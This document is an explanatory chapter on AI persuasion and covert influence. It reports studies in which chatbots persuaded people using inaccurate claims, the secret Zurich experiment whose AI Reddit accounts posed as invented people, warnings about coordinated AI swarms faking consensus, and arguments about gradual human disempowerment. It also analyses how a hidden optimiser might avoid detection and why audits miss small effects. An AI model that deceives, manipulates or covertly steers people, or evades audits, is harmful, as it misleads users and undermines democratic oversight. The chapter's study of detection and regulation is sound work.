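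## What has AI added to the means of influencing groups?

The company in the bypass example could only rearrange stories that other people had written. With a chatbot, it could also have discussed the road with every resident at once and answered each person's objections. Researchers have measured how much such conversations change people's views and, more recently, what happens when AI programs join a group as ordinary members.

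### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models (the programs behind chatbots), which tried to persuade them of a particular view. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement with that view by 8.6 and 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

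Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared was how AI would persuade, made it only about 0.4 points more persuasive. A model trained with ten times the computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

Many of those claims were wrong. Across all the trials, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. This resembles a Goodhart effect, because the methods that made the arguments more persuasive also made them less reliable,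 and someone might take persuasiveness as a sign that an argument is well informed.

The false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to give more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts giving false ones.

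*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found smaller shifts, of 2.5 to 4 points, and no clear advantage for a conversation over a single generic message. The British trials, which were large enough to detect differences that most experiments would miss, found that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a written message.

### Voters and candidates

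Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

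After talking with an AI chatbot, about one in 25 Americans changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in ten people in Canada and Poland, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). About a third of the American effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), which puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

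A campaign would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot. If 1 per cent of an electorate did so and one in 25 of them switched to the campaign's candidate, the margin would change by 2 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points. If 20 per cent took part, it would change by 1.6 points. Participants in the experiments were paid. They also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the experiments tested open persuasion.

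### Chatbots against professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement with a policy, relative to a non-political chat.

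| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The limited AI did no better than the coached debaters, so the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, and whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

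The contest favoured the AI because everyone had to type, whereas canvassers usually work face to face. Both effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters less to a campaign if nobody acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

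The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Most trials of AI persuasion measure opinions as a proxy for behaviour, and on this evidence the proxy is poor. The pattern fits the earlier evidence on elections, which suggested that mobilising supporters is easier than converting opponents. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and other actions may be harder to prompt.

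A short warning can weaken a chatbot's effect on opinions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48 per cent. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no significant further difference.

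Similar warnings had failed with biased writing assistants. People may resist an opponent in an argument more easily than a suggestion they have already adopted as their own sentence, though nobody has tested this directly. Warnings may also reduce trust in AI generally. Orchinik and Rand found no significant reduction, but *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that its strongest message about a chatbot's bias lowered general trust by 0.1 standard deviations.

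### The Reddit experiment

Warnings cannot help people who do not know they are talking to an AI. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes how a University of Zurich team joined these arguments from November 2024 to March 2025, using dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies that the team had reviewed. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments.

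The researchers did not tell the forum's users, its volunteer moderators or Reddit about the experiment. Some of the accounts posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The experiment covertly influenced real people, although its aim was to measure persuasion rather than to bring about a particular collective outcome.

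The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning. The university then promised an investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit also issued formal legal demands against the researchers. The results stayed unpublished because of how the team had obtained them.

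PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeats a claim that the AI's posts were three to six times as persuasive as people's. That figure deserves little weight, because ordinary commenters may not have been trying as hard to win deltas (awards for changing someone's view), and nobody can separate the effect of the AI's arguments from that of its false life stories.

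The episode is more informative about detection. The accounts posted for about four months without the forum exposing them. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that people recognise AI-written text only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. If that is right, the forum's failure is unsurprising. But the accounts may have been easier to catch than their writing was to recognise. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a repost of press coverage and so a weak source, says Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else.

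### When AI programs join the group

AI programs can also change what a group agrees on without arguing for anything. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 play a description game for 40 rounds. In each round, both members of each random pair wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The human players earned money for similarity, so they had a reason to settle on a common description. The researchers varied how many players were AI programs, and players knew only that some might be.

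| AI players out of 24 | Similarity of final descriptions | Whose descriptions prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | Humans' |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | Humans' |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | No strong consensus |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | No strong consensus |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | AI players' |

With three AI players, the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group did, and the descriptions it settled on used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18 AI players, it agreed about as strongly, but on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and comparisons with real things had almost disappeared.

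The researchers told the AI players only to earn as many points as they could by matching their partners, and did not favour any description. But all the AI players were copies of one model, so they started with similar sentences and changed them less than the humans did. Once there were enough AI players, a human's best way to match her next partner was to write as they did. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate aspects of manipulation. In this game, the AI players had an incentive to match and their identities were hidden, but nobody intended a particular outcome, so they influenced the group without steering it.

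The humans in the group with 18 AI players agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three, and tended to think that AI had led the way, but they still adopted it. The mismatch between felt autonomy and behaviour may therefore be the reverse of the one in the magician's card trick, with people going along with a result that does not feel like their own.

These findings need replication. The numbers of human players imply that Chen and colleagues ran one group at each share of AI players, and only six humans played in the last group. As with Music Lab's eight worlds, some of the differences between these groups could be due to chance. The statistical tests cannot rule this out, because they compare individuals who had spent 40 rounds copying one another. The shares at which consensus broke down may also depend on the model. When the researchers used a weaker model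 for the eight AI players, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. The players also had no stake in what the shape was called, whereas people often care a lot about a political opinion.

### Simulated publics

Another study, by He and colleagues, used language models in place of people to study political opinions in groups. The researchers gave 200 simulated people profiles based on real Reddit users, then added 80 AI agents that always argued against the majority's initial view. Compared with a simulation without the agents, opposition to capitalism rose by 33 percentage points and opposition to abortion by 12.5, while opposition to feminism rose by only half a point.

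The paper attributes these differences to the strength of the existing consensus, but its figures do not fit that explanation well. Without the agents, the final majority in favour was largest for capitalism, at 89 per cent, and smallest of the three for feminism, at 80 per cent. Something else about the topics, or about how language models discuss them, probably matters more.

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions in which people also consulted a chatbot that was not arguing for a set position. The chatbot had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed ones, perhaps because it interrupted their agreement. Grisold and Schneider present this as a hypothesis for others to test, and acknowledge that simulating people can understate the differences between real social groups.

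Both studies show what language models do when other language models argue with them. The simulated people have no families, jobs or memories beyond what the researchers supply, and they cannot lose interest and log off. In the first simulation, the agents made up more than a quarter of all participants, no rival campaign replied, and no moderator removed them. The results can suggest experiments, but they do not estimate how far a real public would move.

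### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could soon run large numbers of AI accounts that keep consistent identities, coordinate and adapt to the replies they get. Such accounts could enter many communities and make a fringe opinion look like the view of ordinary people. The danger lies mainly in the false impression of agreement, so no single message needs to be especially persuasive. In Granovetter's riot model, this would correspond to making it look as though more people had already joined the riot.

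Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Because AI can write posts at little cost, it also removes one of the limits on the Russian operation of 2016, which had to pay people to write its posts.

There are several reasons to doubt that a swarm would sway opinion across a whole country. According to the same paper, accounts must get past platforms' identity checks, and the reach of digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness. AI makes messages easier to write but does not give people more time to read them. Rand, who also signed the warning about swarms, says that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is "a high bar to clear". A swarm could partly avoid that problem by posting where people already talk, but it would still compete with everyone else there.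 The Russian accounts reached mostly people who already agreed with them. Nobody has yet measured the effect of a coordinated AI swarm on a real public, so both the warning and the doubts rest on indirect evidence.

### Could society drift without anyone steering it?

Two arguments about the longer term do not depend on a hidden operator. The first, in the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), applies the problem of proxies to society as a whole. It is already easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to make people safe, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it tries enormous numbers of strategies and keeps those that raise a measurable score, and there is no comparable method for goals that nobody can measure.

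He thinks people would at first notice the failures and improve the measures. But as the economy grew more complicated, they would need AI to design the improvements too, and would have to judge that AI by some measurable result. Human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over society's direction, and people might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2019 that this is a version of a familiar problem, in which a person hires someone who knows more than she does and may not serve her interests. Clients have this problem with lawyers and patients with doctors, yet they usually gain from hiring an expert. Hanson saw nothing in the economic theory of such relationships to suggest that smarter agents would cause disaster. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that theory in 2020 and found that it rarely considers agents who see options their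 employers cannot imagine, so it offers limited guidance either way.

Institutions also replace measures that fail, as Britain did when it abandoned £M3 and later targeted inflation itself. Christiano's argument allows for such repairs but depends on optimisation eventually outpacing them. Past cases cannot establish that it will, because people carried out the repairs in all of them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. States that rely on oil revenue often give their citizens less attention because they need less from them. If AI did most of the work, institutions of every kind could need people less.

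This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI disobeying. Each company might replace its staff simply because its competitors had. Companies that no longer relied on human workers could then use their wealth to influence laws and culture. That would make it harder for people to reverse the change by voting, and elections might continue with less and less effect.

One objection is that people could use obedient AI to defend themselves, by asking it to explain what was happening, organise voters and draft laws that shared out the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each system obey its owner is not enough, because owners would still compete, and any company or country that held back to protect people's influence might fall behind. This reply is strongest for military rivals. Within one country, a government can bind all companies by the same rules, provided that it still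 answers to voters.

Institutions may also serve people for reasons other than needing them. Most rich countries support pensioners who no longer work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained a responsive one despite it, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. But oil never made Norwegian workers unnecessary, so the example tests only part of the argument.

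## What would limit or expose a hidden optimiser?

Society could drift without anyone directing it, but covert steering needs an optimiser. To bring about a chosen outcome, the optimiser must reach enough people, predict how they will respond, check whether its influence is working, and persist without being discovered.

A platform's owner has access to its users from the start. An outsider has to win or buy that access and may reach mostly people who already agree, as the Russian accounts of 2016 did. A good model of those users is hard to get, even for a platform. In the simulation where a recommender brought everyone to one opinion, the recommender had exact data on each person's opinion, and nobody was stubborn.

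Influence also fades. Most of the opinion change produced by the AI that beat professional persuaders had disappeared within ten months. To sway a vote, an optimiser would have to keep influencing people until they voted, or act just before they did. Some changes last longer, such as people's decisions to follow accounts that an algorithm has shown them.

An operation is harder to keep secret the longer it runs and the more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The probability that five people keep the secret for five years is 0.99²⁵, or 78 per cent. For fifty people, it is 8 per cent. A foreign government running thousands of fake accounts needs many helpers, but a platform might need only a few engineers to change a ranking.

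### Goodhart's law applies to the optimiser too

An optimiser trying to steer an election has trouble measuring its success because ballots are secret. It has to rely on proxies such as clicks, survey answers and polls.

Suppose a hidden optimiser tests 20 messages whose true effects on support average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. It tests each message on about 1,600 people and compares them with a similar group, which gives a typical error of 1.8 points. As in the happiest town problem, the winning message will appear to raise support by about 3.5 points, but its true effect will average only a quarter of a point. With a million people in each group, the error would almost vanish and the winner's true effect would average about 0.9 points, so this weakness affects small operators much more than platforms.

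Larger samples do not help if the proxy is wrong. The petition experiments suggest that an optimiser that chose its messages using opinion surveys could pick ones that hardly affected what people did.

A hidden optimiser can also spoil its own measurements. If it fills polls with fake respondents, it can no longer use them to learn what the public thinks, and buying likes for its posts hides which ones people actually like. It could run a private survey, but then more people would know about the operation. If it pays a contractor for each voter converted, the contractor has the same reason to inflate its results as the Texarkana teachers had, and a client that needs secrecy can hardly hire an outside evaluator to check them.

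### Rivals, luck and counted votes

If two campaigns each move 1 per cent of voters in opposite directions, neither gains anything. Rivals who do not know about an influence cannot answer it directly, but they can campaign harder when they see their support falling.

Cascades have larger effects but are harder to control, because chance can decide which song becomes a hit or whether a riot spreads. That might suit someone who only wanted to cause disorder, but an optimiser aiming for a particular outcome could easily get a different one.

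A vote count can correct a false impression of what people want. The count in the Wisconsin primary did so, but only after Mandela Barnes had withdrawn because of the polls. A count cannot undo a real change of opinion. In the bypass referendum, an accurate count reflected the change of opinion that the company had brought about.

### Why an outside audit can miss a decisive effect

Suppose half of voters would choose a candidate anyway, and a hidden influence raises that to 51 per cent. To detect it, a researcher could compare people exposed to the influence with people who were not. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect, which is called 80 per cent power. The number of people they need in each group is about

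*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the candidate's shares of support without and with the influence. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a 1-point shift:

*n* = 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001 ≈ 39,200

For a 5-point shift, the same formula gives about 1,600. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

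| People in each group | Smallest shift detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 5 points |
| 2,500 | 4 points |
| 39,200 | 1 point |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points |

An audit of 5,000 people, split evenly into two groups, would miss a 1-point shift in vote share about nine times in ten. The same shift across the whole electorate would change the margin by 2 points, enough to decide a close election. A platform with millions of users could easily measure a shift of that size in their behaviour if it kept good records of what they did, but it would still have no record of how they voted.

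Auditors need fewer people if they question the same ones before and after. If the two answers correlated at 0.8, about 14,000 people per group would be enough to detect a 1-point shift, which is still far more than most audits recruit.

A failure to detect an effect means little unless researchers say how large an effect they could have detected. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes an experiment in which planted popularity had no detectable effect on software downloads, but the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of more than about 86,000 downloads, or 83 per cent of the average.

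### Auditing the program instead of the public

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by measuring what a platform shows people, since a program may affect people's feeds far more than their votes. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), auditors usually recruit volunteers or run automated accounts that imitate users. One audit cited in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 American election. It found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X recommended posts to people who did not follow their authors.

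Browser extensions can record what real users see with only the users' permission. They have worked well for detecting large differences, and 806 people were enough to show that Twitter's algorithm selected angrier posts. But extensions mostly miss what people see on their phones, and they cannot show why a platform ranks posts as it does.

Collecting more data can make an audit less reliable if researchers treat repeated measurements as independent. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, investigated claims that TikTok secretly hides one side's posts on contested issues. In April 2026 they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts, a total of 556,946 observations. When they treated the hourly counts as independent, one side seemed to reach fewer people, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was less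 than one in 10¹⁴⁰. When they compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared.

The hourly counts for a single video are nearly copies of one another, so they add little information. To test the faulty method, Ibrahim and Girmay assigned accounts to the two sides at random, which removed any real difference between them. The method still showed a difference 95 per cent of the time. The pro-Palestinian accounts were also larger than those on the other side and posted mostly in Arabic.

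However, the correct analysis had only 25 to 31 accounts for each of the two main topics, so it could rule out only a large bias, in which a random account from one side would outperform a random account from the other about three times in four. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend that auditors decide on their analysis in advance, adjust for account size and language, and make causal claims only if they have run a randomised experiment on the platform.

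Outsiders can audit a program more easily if they can run it themselves. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok adds context to users' posts. X had published the instructions it gives Grok, so the researchers could apply them to their own set of posts about abortion. Grok supported the writer's position more often when the post opposed abortion than when it defended abortion rights, and the researchers traced this difference to one of X's guidelines.

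Even a small bias of this kind could matter. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model, people read posts that an AI has altered, adjust their opinions and then write posts that the AI alters again. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale and gives their original opinion 20 per cent of the weight and other people's posts 80 per cent. If the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 100, the first posts shift by only 5 points, but opinion eventually settles at about 64. Real people probably give strangers' posts much less weight, and no AI rewrites everything they read.

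### How the known cases came to light

The table shows where the main public evidence came from in some of the cases already described.

| Case | Period | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays' LIBOR submissions | Before and during the financial crisis | Regulators' findings, 2012 |
| Facebook's mood experiment | 2012 | The researchers' own paper, 2014 |
| Instagram's time-spent goals | 2015–17 | Court exhibits, 2026 |
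| Austrian polls | 2016–17 | Messages seized by prosecutors from 2021 |
| Facebook's "meaningful interactions" | From 2018 | Leaked documents, 2021 |
| Angry posts in X's feed | 2023–24 | Outside audits, 2025 and 2026 |

In most of these cases the evidence took two years or more to emerge, and by then any election it might have affected was over. RealPage, by contrast, sold its software openly, but it still took a lawsuit to challenge how the software used competitors' data.

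An accusation of covert steering needs evidence of the aim, the concealment and the effect, so investigators would probably have to combine several sources. Emails and messages can show what people intended. Audits of a feed can't show that, but they can show what a platform promotes, whether or not anyone there intended it. Experiments usually give the clearest evidence of the effect on behaviour, and the platforms have run the largest ones.

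These cases are a biased sample, because operations that stayed secret cannot appear in the table. Many of the people involved also left written records, whereas a single engineer who changed one ranking weight for private reasons might leave much less evidence.

### Does the law open the platforms?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to give outsiders some of the information that platforms hold. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach a tenth of the EU's population each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They must assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections, and undergo independent audits. They must also offer a feed that is not based on profiling and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

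Researchers' access to public data has improved, but only after legal pressure. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7 per cent of researchers' requests. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one research group access before Hungary's election. X has since promised free access and agreed to let eligible researchers collect public posts automatically. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) points out that researchers will have to apply again to find out whether X keeps these promises.

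Private data would be more useful for detecting covert steering, but the law's provision for giving researchers access to it has achieved little so far. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025, and national regulators had received 49 applications by May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One team applied for TikTok data on the first day and learned in February that it had failed five of seven conditions, as it recounts in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Regulators had not approved any application by mid-September, according to Bruns's report from a conference, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

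Bruns also reports that researchers have asked for data on the experiments that platforms constantly run on their own users. Access to this data could do more than any other kind of access to solve the sample-size problem, because a researcher who could read the results of a test on 10 million people would not need to recruit 39,000 volunteers for each group.

Platforms' data would still leave gaps. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, cites studies that found platforms' data services for researchers leave out about half of what Instagram's Explore feed shows users and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. She also notes that TikTok's auditors could not verify whether the company had changed its systems during the audit period. The yearly risk reports are public, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About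 the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found them so long and legalistic that their publication built an AI tool to search them.

Regulators can demand information directly. In October 2026 Meta, TikTok and X lost a court challenge to the British regulator Ofcom, which had asked how many users saw harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The right to a feed without profiling is probably a weaker protection, because in the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not reverse its apparent effect on opinion.

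### The ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025), a system can break the law through its effect, even if nobody intended it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), by contrast, objects that the ban covers only intentional manipulation.

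The ban would still probably miss the company in the bypass example, even if an AI had reordered the stories. The company's conduct fits well with one technique in the guidelines, "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. But the guidelines also require a substantial impact on behaviour, and they exclude lawful persuasion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the harm has to be physical, psychological or financial. It adds that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm in this sense.

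The company had only a small influence on most voters, and losing control of a referendum does not fit easily into any of the three categories of harm. A regulator could argue that the harm is significant because the guidelines count the number of people affected as a factor. But the law is better suited to a chatbot that talks one person out of her savings than to a slight influence on a whole town. Tsirtsis and colleagues also conclude that existing EU law may be insufficient for AI that comes between people and shapes their opinions.

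Companies that break the Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. No case under the manipulation ban appears to have become public by early December 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the first formal requests for information under the Commission's new powers, sent in August, concerned copyright and the safety of AI models. The Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Leaked documents and seized messages have been the best evidence of intent, so this channel could prove as useful as the fines.

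### Can better metrics resist optimisation?

Institutions can also make their measures harder to exploit, for example by combining several. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, an error above 10 occurred once in a thousand cases. If an institution used the median of three such measures with independent errors, the median's error would exceed 10 only if at least two of the three errors did, which would happen about three times in a million.

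This protection disappears if the same trick raises all the measures. Angry posts can attract comments, shares and viewing time together, so a platform that combined these would gain little protection. It would do better to add a measure that anger does not raise, such as users' answers about which posts they want to see. Britain used three measures of money, but this did not make its monetary targets reliable.

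Another way is to keep people uncertain about which measure will count. The teacher in the earlier example earned 1 point for an hour of substance and 3 for an hour of display. Suppose the inspectors always count substance but count only one of four kinds of display, which they draw by lot at the end of the year. An hour spent on any one kind of display now earns an average of 0.75 points, so she can expect to earn more by preparing her lessons. This works only if she cannot find out the result of the draw early and no single activity improves all four kinds of display.

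There is little direct evidence on how well secret or changing metrics work. Publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's 2018 system without seeing its formula, because they could see which posts did well. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions*, argue that people generally need only partial information to adapt to a platform's rules, although they tested their model against a scoring scheme they designed themselves.

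A secret metric also makes it easier for its owner to steer people covertly. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's bias to a particular guideline because X had published Grok's instructions. A platform could change its ranking weights regularly, show the current ones to auditors and publish the old ones. People trying to game the ranking would learn the weights too late to use them, while outsiders could still check what the platform had been rewarding.
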